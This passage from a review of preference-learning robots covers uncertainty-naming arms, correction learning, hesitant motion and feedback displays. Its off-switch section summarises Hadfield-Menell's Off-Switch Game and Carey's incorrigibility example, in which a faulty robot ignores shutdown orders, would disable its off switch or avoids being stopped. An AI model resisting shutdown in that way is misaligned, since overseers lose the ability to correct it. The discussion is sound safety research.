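This is the most direct evidence that people teach better when a learner shows them what it knows, and the effect is small even under favourable conditions. People had to paraphrase each statement before continuing, so they at least looked at it. The hidden second teacher also guaranteed that their understanding of what the robot knew would become outdated, so someone teaching a robot alone may benefit less from being shown what it knows. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran two conditions in which the robot chose its own questions, but left them out of the analysis, so their results don't show whether ordinary people who know what a robot has learned can teach it faster than it would learn by asking its own questions.

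## A robot arm that names what it is unsure about

Mirenzi and Admoni's simulated robot showed people pairs of table settings and left them to infer what it had yet to learn. A robot can also tell people outright which feature it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues had their coffee-carrying arm name a feature and ask for new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), they named the feature and then had people choose between pairs of routes. Both studies measure how naming a gap affects the reward function the robot learns, which makes them the most direct tests of targeting so far.

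### Variation as a warning sign

To find what the robot is unsure about, its software measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Someone who is watching the laptop will tend to pass it at a similar distance every time, while someone concentrating on the cup may pass the laptop at 20 centimetres, then 50, then 35.

Learning software usually treats a feature that varies in this way as unimportant. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to score how precisely robots carry out tasks such as inserting a peg. From 30 successful demonstrations, its software works out which relative positions and angles stay nearly constant, and it penalises a robot only for straying from those. The angle of a cube on its target varies, so the software accepts any angle. Across seven simulated tasks, the method identified constraints with 94%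 accuracy. But those demonstrations came from scripted software, which performed the critical steps reliably while the researchers deliberately varied the free parts of the motion. A person's demonstrations can also vary because nobody can attend to everything at once.

Merker and colleagues therefore treat wide variation as a reason to ask. To decide what counts as wide, their software compares the person's demonstrations with simulated ones:

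1. It simulates a demonstrator for every combination of features that someone might attend to, and generates 20 demonstrations from each.
2. It repeatedly draws ten of these demonstrations at random and calculates each feature's variance, a standard measure of spread.
3. For each feature, it sorts the variances into two distributions, one from demonstrators who attended to the feature and one from demonstrators who ignored it.
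4. It calculates the feature's variance in the person's own demonstrations and checks how probable that value is under each distribution.
5. It multiplies these probabilities together for every possible set of neglected features, allows for how plausible each set was beforehand, and picks the most probable set.

Suppose the software considers only laptop distance and uprightness. The laptop variance is nine times as probable if the person ignored the laptop, and the uprightness variance is 19 times as probable if they watched the cup. If every set was equally plausible beforehand, the sets compare as follows.

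| Neglected features | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Laptop distance | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Uprightness | 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Both | 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.045 |

The robot would ask about the laptop.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features vary independently, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If a bystander sits right behind the laptop, someone who keeps the cup away from the laptop will also keep it away from the bystander, and both features will look well taught. The method probably also misjudges features that the practice set-up never tests. If the laptop is so far from the route that its distance hardly changes, the variance of that distance will be low, and the software is likely to treat this as a sign that the person was being careful about it.

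### A guess about what most people mind

Some features vary because hardly anyone cares about them, such as the distance from the cup to an apple on the table. Asking about the apple would waste the person's time, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets to compare, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. Before looking for neglected features, the software therefore queries a language model, GPT-5.2, about each feature. The prompt describes the task and has the model judge whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome. If this is unclear, the model must label the feature irrelevant. In simulations that added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, the robot that filtered out irrelevant features did at least as well as robots that asked about features at random.

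Demonstrations alone can't show whether a person overlooked something or doesn't care about it, so the filter relies on the language model's common sense about people in general. That is enough for laptops and apples. But someone who has just filled the bowl with salad may object to hot coffee passing over it, and if the filter has removed the bowl, the robot will never ask about it. The opposite error seems less serious, since a person who doesn't care about the laptop only gets an unnecessary request.

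That request could still mislead the robot, because it calls for a demonstration that focuses on the laptop and gives the person no way to say "I don't mind". An indifferent person might keep well clear of the laptop just because the robot mentioned it, and the software would learn a preference that the person doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, but they leave this for future work.

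### Adjusting for attention

Once the robot has named a feature, its software has to interpret the new demonstrations with that in mind. People's corrections rarely isolate what they mean to change. Anca Dragan, Andrea Bajcsy and two colleagues had addressed this problem in a paper on learning from corrections one feature at a time, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Merker and colleagues use the robot's own request as evidence of what the person was attending to. If the robot has asked about the laptop, the software makes these assumptions:

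| Feature | Attention in the first demonstrations | Attention in the new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | Low | High |
| Person distance, height, uprightness | High | Low |

The software multiplies each feature's weight by this assumed attention. Suppose uprightness has a weight of 2, and someone concentrating on the laptop lets the cup tilt, so that its uprightness total drops from 5 to 3. If the software assumes full attention to the cup, the route's score falls by 4. That makes the route about 55 times less likely than an upright one, so the tilt is strong evidence that uprightness matters less than previously estimated. If the software assumes a tenth of full attention, the score falls by only 0.4. The tilted route is then about 1.5 times less likely, and the tilt hardly changes the estimate.

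Merker and colleagues first tested this on simulated people, who gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then up to five more demonstrations. The robot learned faster when it asked about the features it had diagnosed than when it asked about random ones, and it did almost as well as a robot that was given the right answer. The simulated people always attended to the feature the robot named and ignored the rest, so these tests could not show how real people would respond.

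### Three ways to ask for a demonstration

For the May user study, 12 people with moderate experience of robots guided a real arm as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The researchers told them that the robot was "bad at this task" and that their demonstrations should focus on just what it didn't understand. Each person taught it under three conditions, in varying order:

- With no guidance, the robot only asked them to show it how to move the mug.
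- In the second condition, the robot first carried the mug along the route it currently rated best, then asked them to show it a better way.
- In the third, it said that it was uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, or to the person, and asked them to focus on that.

An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud. People gave three demonstrations about each of the two distances in each condition, making 216 in all. The software added each set of three to the same starting demonstrations and learned a reward function from the combined set.

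The learned reward function improved by 0.021 on average when people were given the sentence, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of true rewards among the test routes. It got worse by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot's attempt. The sentence's advantage over both is statistically significant, though it is only about 4% of the scale.

People also reported which features they had emphasised. Each row of the table covers 24 sets of demonstrations, two from each person.

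| Before demonstrating | Only the uncertain feature | That feature and others | Only other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Watched the robot's attempt | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Heard the sentence | 12 | 11 | 1 |

By this measure, the sentence worked as intended. People said they emphasised the uncertain feature in 23 of the 24 sets, and in half of the sets they emphasised nothing else. The experimenter had just told them to focus on that feature, so their answers may partly reflect the instruction.

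Seeing the robot's attempt seems to have misled some people. With it, people missed the uncertain feature entirely in nine sets, compared with four when they had no guidance. A route can look wrong in several ways, and the most visible flaw may not be the one the robot is unsure about. Showing the best route so far, the obvious alternative to the revealing questions in *Here's What I've Learned*, gave people no measurable advantage over no guidance in this study.

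### Where the improvement came from

The comparison between the three conditions changed two things at once. The software applied the attention weighting only to demonstrations that followed the sentence, and assumed equal attention in the other two. Merker and colleagues argue that this is fair because only the sentence justifies assuming that people attended to the feature. They then separated the two changes.

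When the software assumed equal attention throughout, demonstrations given after the sentence made the reward function worse by 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the software applied the weighting to all three conditions, the gap narrowed substantially. Results were still better with the sentence, but the remaining differences were not statistically significant. A study of 12 people could easily fail to detect a modest difference.

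The unguided demonstrations may have benefited because the weighting has two effects. It makes the software rely more on the new demonstrations for the laptop, and it discounts whatever the first demonstrations implied about the laptop. For the second effect, the robot must correctly diagnose what it is unsure about, but it doesn't have to tell the person, and the person doesn't have to cooperate. Merker and colleagues do not report how much each effect contributes. If most of the improvement comes from discounting the first demonstrations, a robot could get much of the benefit without saying anything.

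The study may also understate how much a sentence can help. The researchers reminded everyone of all four objectives before each condition, and people with no guidance emphasised the uncertain feature, among others, in 20 of 24 sets. A person at home who had forgotten about the laptop would gain more from hearing about it. The robot was also unsure about the same two distances in every condition, first from the person and then from the laptop. Half of the participants heard the sentence before the unguided condition, so they could have guessed what the robot needed to learn.

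### How the demonstrations changed

The demonstrations show a less clear effect than the self-reports. On average, people who heard the sentence kept almost the same distance from the laptop as people with no guidance (0.380 compared with 0.378 on the study's scale), and almost the same distance from the person (0.418 compared with 0.412). The spread between participants did change, and the next table gives it as a multiple of the spread without guidance.

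| Feature | Robot unsure about the person | Robot unsure about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to person | 4.5 (named) | 2.0 |
| Distance to laptop | 3.4 | 2.2 (named) |
| Uprightness | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Height above table | 1.5 | 1.1 |

People varied more on the features the robot didn't name, which fits the idea that they were less careful about those features. They varied most on the named feature, because they interpreted the robot's sentence in the two conflicting ways described earlier. They could tell from the sentence which feature the robot was unsure about, but not what kind of answer it needed. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

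This spread also complicates the detection method's assumption that variation signals inattention. Here, more attention went with more variation, at least between people. The software examines one person's demonstrations at a time, so it would not have confused these participants with careless ones. But it would treat a person as inattentive if they showed one close pass and one wide pass to convey that both are acceptable.

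The sentence did not make teaching noticeably easier. On the NASA workload questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100, people rated the task at 25.6 with the sentence, 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot, and the differences are not significant. Demonstrations took about the same time in every condition. The researchers had expected a narrower task to be less demanding, but people still had to move the same arm the same number of times. The sentence would more likely save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations needed, but the study fixed that number at three.

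Five people preferred the sentence, five preferred the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked the attempt wanted something concrete to correct, and one described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". However, the robot had learned no more when it showed its attempt than when it gave no guidance. One person who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction.

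### Correcting the starting belief

In the May study, the robot responded to poor demonstrations by asking for more, even though people might have found the feature hard to demonstrate. In October, Merker and colleagues switched to preference queries, which ask people to choose between two routes. Choosing takes little effort, but the robot still has to show the right pairs, and the first demonstrations can prevent it from doing so.

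In the earlier example of ten inattentive choices, the software's belief that the laptop matters fell from 0.5 to about 0.01. That cuts the expected information gain of a question about the laptop from 0.13 bits to less than 0.01, so the software would ask about something else. Even if it did ask about the laptop, the answers would first have to raise the belief back to 0.5. The table shows how the belief recovers, with and without a reset, if the person picks the farther route every time.

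| Answers so far | Belief carried over from the demonstrations | Belief reset before the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.79 | Above 0.99 |

Merker and colleagues call their version of this reset an informed prior, a prior being a system's belief before new evidence arrives. The software learns from the demonstrations in the usual way and summarises the result as a bell curve over the possible weights. It then keeps the estimates for features that the demonstrations taught well. For underspecified features, it discards the estimate, resets the weight to zero and leaves it free to change. For features that the language model classifies as irrelevant, it also resets the weight to zero but makes it hard to change.

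How firmly the software constrains a weight depends on the language model's confidence. The software asks the model about each feature ten times and treats the feature as irrelevant if most of the answers are that it is. It then multiplies the typical precision of the well-taught weights by the share of answers that the feature is irrelevant, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. If the well-taught weights have a typical standard deviation of 0.10, their precision is 100. A feature judged irrelevant in all ten answers also gets a precision of 100, while one judged irrelevant in only six gets 60, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13. A narrow majority therefore constrains the weight almost as firmly as a unanimous vote, and a person with an unusual preference would need to give many answers to overcome it.

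In simulations, the informed prior outperformed standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gap, 30.8% after four questions, came in a task where the arm carried a pointed utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the tip faced them. A version that only held the irrelevant features near zero gained less, which suggests much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates.

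Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife past a stove and a box that stood in for a cat. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the cat, the standard method still hadn't learned to keep enough distance from it after ten questions, and the knife passed substantially closer to the box than with the informed prior. When the demonstrations had not accounted for blade direction, the two methods behaved alike, because the available routes varied so much in blade direction that even the standard method found plenty of informative comparisons.

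### Telling people what to look at

The informed prior improves the robot's questions, and explaining what the robot is unsure about might also help people answer them better. In the October user study, people received an explanation once before each set of questions. They were told that the robot was uncertain about how to handle, for example, the distance to the laptop, and were asked to focus on this when comparing the two routes.

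Twelve people each answered 80 questions, ten about each of two neglected features in each of four conditions. Each condition used either the standard or the informed prior, with or without an explanation. People compared simulated routes on a screen because a real arm could not safely perform all of them. The researchers again gave them the four objectives, and showed them three good routes at the start of each condition.

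| Condition | Improvement over standard questions | Workload | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The improvements are in the reward the robot recovered after ten questions. Each is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of people's individual gains, so it reflects how consistent the gains were as well as how large. The informed prior and the explanation each helped significantly, by about the same amount. Together they helped significantly more than the sum of their separate effects.

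The interaction makes sense because an answer is informative only if the routes differ on the uncertain feature and the person is judging that difference. The informed prior supplies pairs of routes that differ on that feature, and the explanation directs people's attention to the difference.

An improvement of 5.84 standard deviations is extraordinarily large for a study of people, which the design partly explains. A simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, produced the flawed starting data for each task from a single random seed, so everyone began with an identical robot and differed only in their answers. The result shows that the two aids work very reliably from those starting points, but the study did not test how well they work after a real person's first attempt at teaching. If the software credited answers given after an explanation to the named feature, as the weighting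 did in May, part of the explanation's effect may again come from the learning rule. The October analysis does not separate the two.

Explanations also lowered workload by about seven points, which the sentence had not done significantly in May. People found the questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better. The informed prior had no such effects by itself. A robot that asks better questions without explaining them may learn more, but people don't appear to notice. They ranked that condition last on average, although the rankings do not differ significantly.

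Merker and colleagues compared these workload ratings with those from the people who had given demonstrations after hearing the sentence in May. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but that difference could be due to chance, and the scores were nearly equal without the physical rating. Choosing between routes is less physically demanding, but there is no evidence that it takes less thought.

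### The cost of a narrow focus

If an explanation directs people's attention to one feature, the robot stops learning about the others. In the October simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that combined the informed prior with an explanation did best after a few questions and then got worse as more answers arrived. With two neglected features, it did not get worse.

The decline occurs because the software represents preferences as weights whose squares cannot sum to more than 1. Suppose all four features matter equally and each has a weight of 0.5. If a run of answers about the laptop raises its weight to 0.9, the other three weights can be no larger than about 0.25 each if they stay equal. The robot now values distance from the laptop more than three times as much as an upright cup, although nobody has told it how the two compare.

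Some participants felt this conflict. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest, and another "liked balancing" the features personally. The obvious remedy is to widen the explanation as the robot learns, so the robot first asks people to consider the laptop and later asks them to weigh it against everything else. Merker and colleagues leave open when to switch and whether changing the instruction partway through would confuse people.

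The decline may be milder with real people. In the simulations, the standard method did worse with an explanation than without one once the results had levelled off. With people, the explanation clearly improved the result after ten questions. Ten questions may have been too few for the harm to show. But the simulated people also behaved unrealistically, weighing every feature evenly without an explanation and only the named feature with one. Real people probably struggle to compare two routes on four features at once, so a hint improves their answers, and few would ignore a visibly tipping cup just because the explanation named another feature.

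### The right feature and an assigned preference

In both user studies, the researchers chose which feature the starting demonstrations would neglect, and the robot always named that feature correctly. They did this to study the effect of an explanation separately from the accuracy of the diagnosis. As a result, the detection method has been tested only on simulated demonstrators, who either attended to a feature strongly or ignored it completely. The reference distributions came from the same kind of simulated demonstrators, which made the test data very favourable to the method. Merker and colleagues note that a real person's attention may come and go within a single movement.

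A robot that names the wrong feature could do more harm than one that names nothing. Suppose the person has neglected the laptop but the robot says it is unsure about height. People who follow the explanation will concentrate on height and pay less attention to everything else, including the laptop. The attention weighting will then discount what the first demonstrations taught about height, which was sound, but not what they taught about the laptop. The simulated robots that asked about random features give some idea of the harm. They often named features that the person had already taught well, and they learned more slowly. Real people might notice the mistake and object, as one of Simon's teachers wanted to, but neither study gave them a reason to.

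Both studies also assigned participants their preferences, as laboratory studies usually do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) likewise assigned participants a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the ideal route beside the robot's current one. Participants typed corrections until the robot behaved as the researchers had specified. Participants in such studies can always answer a question about the laptop, because the instructions contain the answer.

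People teaching their own robot may not have a preference about the feature it names. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that software agents wrongly assume users arrive with well-formed preferences. According to the paper, users often know too little to have a complete set, and may be unable to answer a question about a particular feature without help. A person who has never considered how close coffee should come to a laptop might need to see a few routes, or hear what could go wrong, before forming a view. If the robot only names the laptop and asks for a demonstration, the person may make up a distance on the spot, and the robot's software would treat that distance as better evidence than anything they had shown it before.

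## Robots that act cautiously when preferences are unclear

People can teach a robot arm by correcting it as it works, without demonstrating what they want in advance. The robot acts on its current estimate of what the person wants, and the person pushes the arm if they want something else. What people correct therefore depends on what the robot does while it is still unsure. Losey and O'Malley proposed that their coffee-carrying arm should approach whatever it is unsure about while people are there to correct it, and keep away once the corrections have stopped.

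### What the robot learns from a push

Earlier software compared the robot's route before and after a push. It raised the weight of every feature that the push had increased, lowered the weight of every feature that the push had decreased, and scaled every change by the same fixed rate. Losey and O'Malley replaced the fixed rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an unknown quantity from noisy measurements:

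new weights = old weights + gain × (feature totals of the corrected route − feature totals of the robot's route)

The gain is higher for weights the robot is less sure about, and lower when people's corrections are noisy.

Suppose the arm's estimate of the laptop weight is fairly certain, with a variance of 0.01, and its estimate of the table weight is uncertain, with a variance of 1. The noise in a correction also has a variance of 1. The simplest version of the filter treats each feature separately, and the gain is the feature's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. The gain is about 0.01 for the laptop and 0.5 for the table. If a push adds 0.4 to the distance from both, the laptop weight changes by 0.004 and the table weight by 0.2. This is sensible if the laptop estimate is right, because the robot's route already allowed for the laptop and the push was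 probably about something else.

After the push, the variance for the table has halved to 0.5. It would have halved whatever the person had done, because the filter calculates the new variance from the situation, not from the push. The robot can therefore calculate in advance how much a correction will reduce its uncertainty. But the variance also falls as much after a careless push as after a careful one, so a push from someone who was thinking only about the laptop still lowers the variance for the table.

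### Inviting corrections, then avoiding risks

While people are correcting it, the robot chooses the situation that will leave it with the least uncertainty. It can change where the arm starts or, in a virtual environment, where the laptop and table are. When it is equally unsure about the laptop and the table, it starts between them. When it is less sure about the table, it starts closer to the table, so that the person's push is likely to reveal something about it. The person doesn't need to know what the robot is unsure about, because the robot chooses situations that direct their corrections toward that uncertainty.

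Losey and O'Malley tested this only on simulated people, in 48 layouts that varied the starting point and the positions of the laptop and table. The simulated person always found the point on the robot's route furthest from where they wanted it and moved that point closer. Robots with the Kalman filter learned faster and lost less reward than a robot with the older method. Choosing the layout helped most when the robot began with a good estimate of one preference and a poor estimate of the other. But these simulated people never overlooked a mistake or decided one wasn't worth a push.

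Once the corrections stop, the robot plans cautiously. For two features, it considers five sets of weights: its best estimate and four alternatives about one standard deviation away. Ideally, it would choose the route whose worst score across the five is highest. That is hard to compute for a real arm, so the software finds the best route for each set of weights and follows the one with the lowest score. Losey and O'Malley illustrate this behaviour in simulated scenes but don't measure how much it increases or reduces reward.

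### A short route and a wide one

A robot can also hedge by choosing the route with the best average score. Suppose a short route near the laptop is worth 10 if the person does not mind and 0 if they do, while a wide route is worth 7 either way. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that the person does not mind, the short route is worth 6 on average, so the robot takes the wide one. It takes the short route only if that chance is above 70%. A robot that plans for the worst case would take the wide route unless it was certain that the person did not mind.

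An onlooker learns little from seeing a robot take the wide route, because a robot that is 60% sure the person doesn't mind will take it, and so will one that is certain the person does mind. The onlooker learns much more from the short route, since a robot will take it only if it is fairly confident that the person doesn't mind.

The person is also less likely to correct the robot when it takes the wide route. They lose 7 points if the robot wrongly takes the short route, but only 3 if it wrongly takes the wide one. If getting up to push the arm is as bad for them as losing 4 points, they will correct the first mistake but put up with the second, and a robot that is 60% sure may keep taking the wide route indefinitely. This does little harm if the robot has finished learning, but during a lesson it means the robot stays unsure of what the person prefers.

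The robot also can't safely treat the lack of a push as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them, the arm headed for the right hole in 75% of its 64 attempts, and for the other half in 25%. People missed more of the less accurate robot's mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to trust the more accurate robot and miss more of its mistakes.

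| Robot | Mistakes that people left uncorrected | Correct movements that people "corrected" |
|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 3% | 10% |
| Right 25% of the time | 11% | 2% |

These figures imply that about a quarter of the movements people left uncorrected were mistakes when the robot performed poorly, compared with about 1% when it performed well. (The paper also gives 4% and 7% for this measure, which do not fit its other numbers.) Silence is therefore least reliable when a robot still has a lot to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the poorer one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. The holes had right answers, so people may be even more lenient when the only standard is their own preferences.

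When people step in is also informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. One version of the software assumed that people thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they intervened. Another assumed that they thought it had improved to a peak and then got worse. The robot's behaviour before the intervention was particularly useful for predicting corrections, and people's changes to its route were particularly useful for inferring their goal. But timing also depends on the robot's track record. In the 2025 experiment, people stepped in about a second earlier with the better robot, unless its movements disguised where it was going.

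### Movements that show doubt

A robot can take the wide route and still show that it is unsure. It might start slowly, pause where the two routes divide, or move slightly towards the laptop and draw back. A robot that is certain the person minds would do none of these things. Where the arm hesitates could also suggest what the robot is unsure about.

Hough and Schlangen built this kind of signal into a simple robot that picks up puzzle pieces with an electromagnet. They drew on the idea of grounding from dialogue research, which is the process by which two speakers establish that they have understood each other. Their robot cannot speak, so they treat its movements as its side of the conversation. The exchange works as follows:

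1. A person says, for example, "take the green Z". After each word, the software updates the probability that the speaker means each piece.
2. It measures its confidence by the gap between the two most probable pieces, and starts moving once the gap reaches 0.05.
3. The arm moves more slowly when its confidence is low. Above the piece, it waits for 3 seconds × (1 − confidence) before picking it up.
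4. If the speaker says "no", the software rules out that piece and looks for another.

If the two most likely pieces have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, the gap is 0.3 and the arm waits 2.1 seconds. With a gap of 0.9, it waits only 0.3 seconds. So the speaker has more time to object when an objection is more likely to be needed. A comparison version also accepted "no", but always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds.

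The 11 observers rated eight clips of each version, on scales from 1 to 7, for how well the robot understood its instructions and how confident it was. Their ratings of understanding closely matched the robot's own measure, with correlations of 0.92 when its movements varied with its confidence and 0.84 when they did not. This is probably because anyone can see a robot head for the wrong piece and change course. Only the confidence ratings were clearly more accurate when the movements varied. The analysis overstates how certain the result is, because it treats the 88 ratings of each version as independent when they came from 11 people watching the same eight clips.

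The observers were also not the ones giving instructions, so the study shows that people can see a robot's doubt, but not that seeing it would help a speaker correct the robot sooner or more accurately. Waiting may have a drawback too. *Investigating Fluidity for Human-Robot Interaction with Real-time, Real-world Grounding Strategies* (Hough and Schlangen, 2016), an earlier study of the same robot, compared fluid responses with safer waiting, and people thought the more fluid version understood better.

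Slowness alone is a poor signal of uncertainty. When Zhou and colleagues asked 61 people to describe a robot arm in their own words, the most common descriptions included "careful" and "deliberate", which suggest competence, but also "hesitant" and "indecisive", which suggest a lack of it. In a follow-up experiment that compared ways of changing speed, people rated the arm as most competent and most confident when it started fast and then slowed down. They thought it was preparing to hand over a cup. An arm that slows as it nears a laptop might similarly seem fully in control.

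Pauses and retreats are clearer signs of hesitation. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) showed 55 people animations of an arm approaching an object in four different ways. In the hesitant version, the arm accelerated gently, paused five times and retreated three times. Thirty-four people called it hesitant and 14 called it fearful. When participants described it in their own words, they most often said "confused". When only the number of retreats varied, 54 of the 55 judged the arm more hesitant with five retreats than with one. Participants saw all four versions together and chose from a list that included the four intended labels, so some may have chosen by elimination.

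Bector and colleagues designed these movements to express doubt about what a robot perceives, not about what a person wants. The setting also affects how people read them. Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) note in *Dance2Hesitate* that people may take a pause for caution in one situation and for a malfunction in another. To give designers examples to work from, they recorded dancers guiding a robot arm, with three degrees of hesitancy, towards a tower of wooden blocks. They have not yet tested how viewers interpret the movements.

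Hesitation might discourage the corrections it is meant to invite. Zhou and colleagues found that a pause makes a robot look less competent, and Wang and colleagues found that people let more mistakes pass when a robot has a poor record. Nobody in either study had to respond to a hesitant robot, so this is only a possibility. Explaining the problem in words may help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that got stuck in public places, passersby helped 29 times. In 27 of these cases, they had first looked through a peephole in the robot and read what it was unsure about.

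### When it pays to wait

A robot arm that moves towards the laptop and then stops is in effect proposing the short route and giving the person a chance to refuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot gains from doing this. The robot in the game aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether an action would be good or bad for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

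If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The value of waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

- the chance that the action is good × the average benefit if it is
- the chance that the action is bad × the average harm if it is

The same calculation works for the two routes, with the wide route taking the place of switching off. The short route is 3 points better than the wide one if the person doesn't mind and 7 points worse if they do. If the robot is 60% sure the person doesn't mind, the short route's expected gain is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points and its expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points, so waiting is worth the smaller amount, 1.8 points.

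| Chance that the person doesn't mind | Short route | Wide route | Propose the short route and wait | Gain from waiting | Waiting pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 7 | 7.15 | 0.15 | 2% of the time |
| 60% | 6 | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 70% | 7 | 7 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 50% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 7 | 9.85 | 0.35 | 11% |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 | Never pays |

Waiting helps most at 70%, where the robot has no reason to prefer either route. It helps little when the robot is nearly certain, and a short delay or slight annoyance would then cancel the benefit.

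The last column allows for people who sometimes approve a route they dislike or refuse one they would have liked. The surer the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be for waiting for their decision to be worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief follows a bell curve. In their model, the value of waiting rises with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow their real interests. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

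In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. The game ends after one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the person in some other way, it might do better to disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide.

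### When the right preference is missing

The argument for waiting depends on the person's real preference being among those the robot considers. Suppose the robot has no feature for the laptop and values the short route at 10 under every hypothesis, although the route is worth 0 to someone who minds it. If the robot assumes that people answer wrongly 10% of the time, it calculates that proposing the route is worth 9.7 and taking it without asking is worth 10. It therefore doesn't wait, and if the person objects anyway, it treats the objection as a mistake.

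Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that such a robot may ignore an instruction to shut down even when it is unsure what the person wants. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. The faulty robot doesn't know which group the person belongs to, but the risky action looks better in both cases, so nothing the person says will change its choice.

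In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the action is harmful. These cases lower the person's average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the remaining cases can add. Adding a shutdown instruction that the robot is free to ignore makes no difference. If the designers instead force the robot to obey it, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gains them 0.9 points on average. But the benefit disappears if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which the person could give the instruction.

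Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave errors of this kind to future work. Bobu and colleagues' method, in which a robot loses confidence when none of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour, would catch some of them. Carey argues that protecting a robot against only some errors leaves it exposed to the rest, and that no practical system can consider every preference a person might have. Designers should therefore look for a stopping mechanism that depends on one small, verified part of the software rather than on the whole model of what people want. Some robot arms already have something similar. The one that Wang and colleagues used gives way to any push, so a person can move the cup away from the laptop even if the software then learns the wrong thing from the push.

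## Displays that show a system's estimate of its user

When a robot arm slows down or hesitates, people have to guess what it is unsure about. A coloured marker at the spot where the arm plans to go reduces the guesswork. Some designers put the system's whole estimate of its user on a screen, where the user can check it and sometimes change it. Many of these displays show only a best guess, without showing how much evidence supports it.

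### Screens, headsets and wristbands

The review by Habibian and colleagues compares the ways a robot can communicate with the person teaching it. Screens are cheap and can show almost anything, but they flatten three-dimensional movements and draw the teacher's eyes away from the robot. An augmented-reality headset overlays the same information on the real workspace. The review describes a comparison by Diehl and colleagues in which people were equally likely to misjudge a robot's planned movements with a headset and with a screen, though they found the headset more natural.

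Sound and touch suit short alerts because people notice them without looking. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues wrapped inflatable displays around a robot arm's joints, and the robot inflated those at the joint it was unsure how to move, so someone guiding the arm by hand could feel which joint that was. Mullen and colleagues combined a headset that showed what a robot had learned with a wristband that vibrated when the robot needed help, and the combination worked better than either device alone.

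Most studies of such signals give people a questionnaire after the session, with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned." The answers measure how well people think they understand the robot. The eight people who misread the PR2's gaze also said that it helped them. Researchers can instead record eye movements or brain activity during the lesson, but Habibian and colleagues note that nobody has established how closely these measurements reflect a person's mental model.

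### Teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair

In the review's own case study, 12 people taught a robot arm to pick up wooden chair legs and insert them into a base. The researchers had trained the arm on too few examples to convey the whole task. When people saw a mistake, they stopped the arm and guided it to the right position, or waypoint, and the software retrained on the correction. Each person taught the arm under three conditions, in varying order.

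| Condition | Where the robot planned to go | How sure it was |
|---|---|---|
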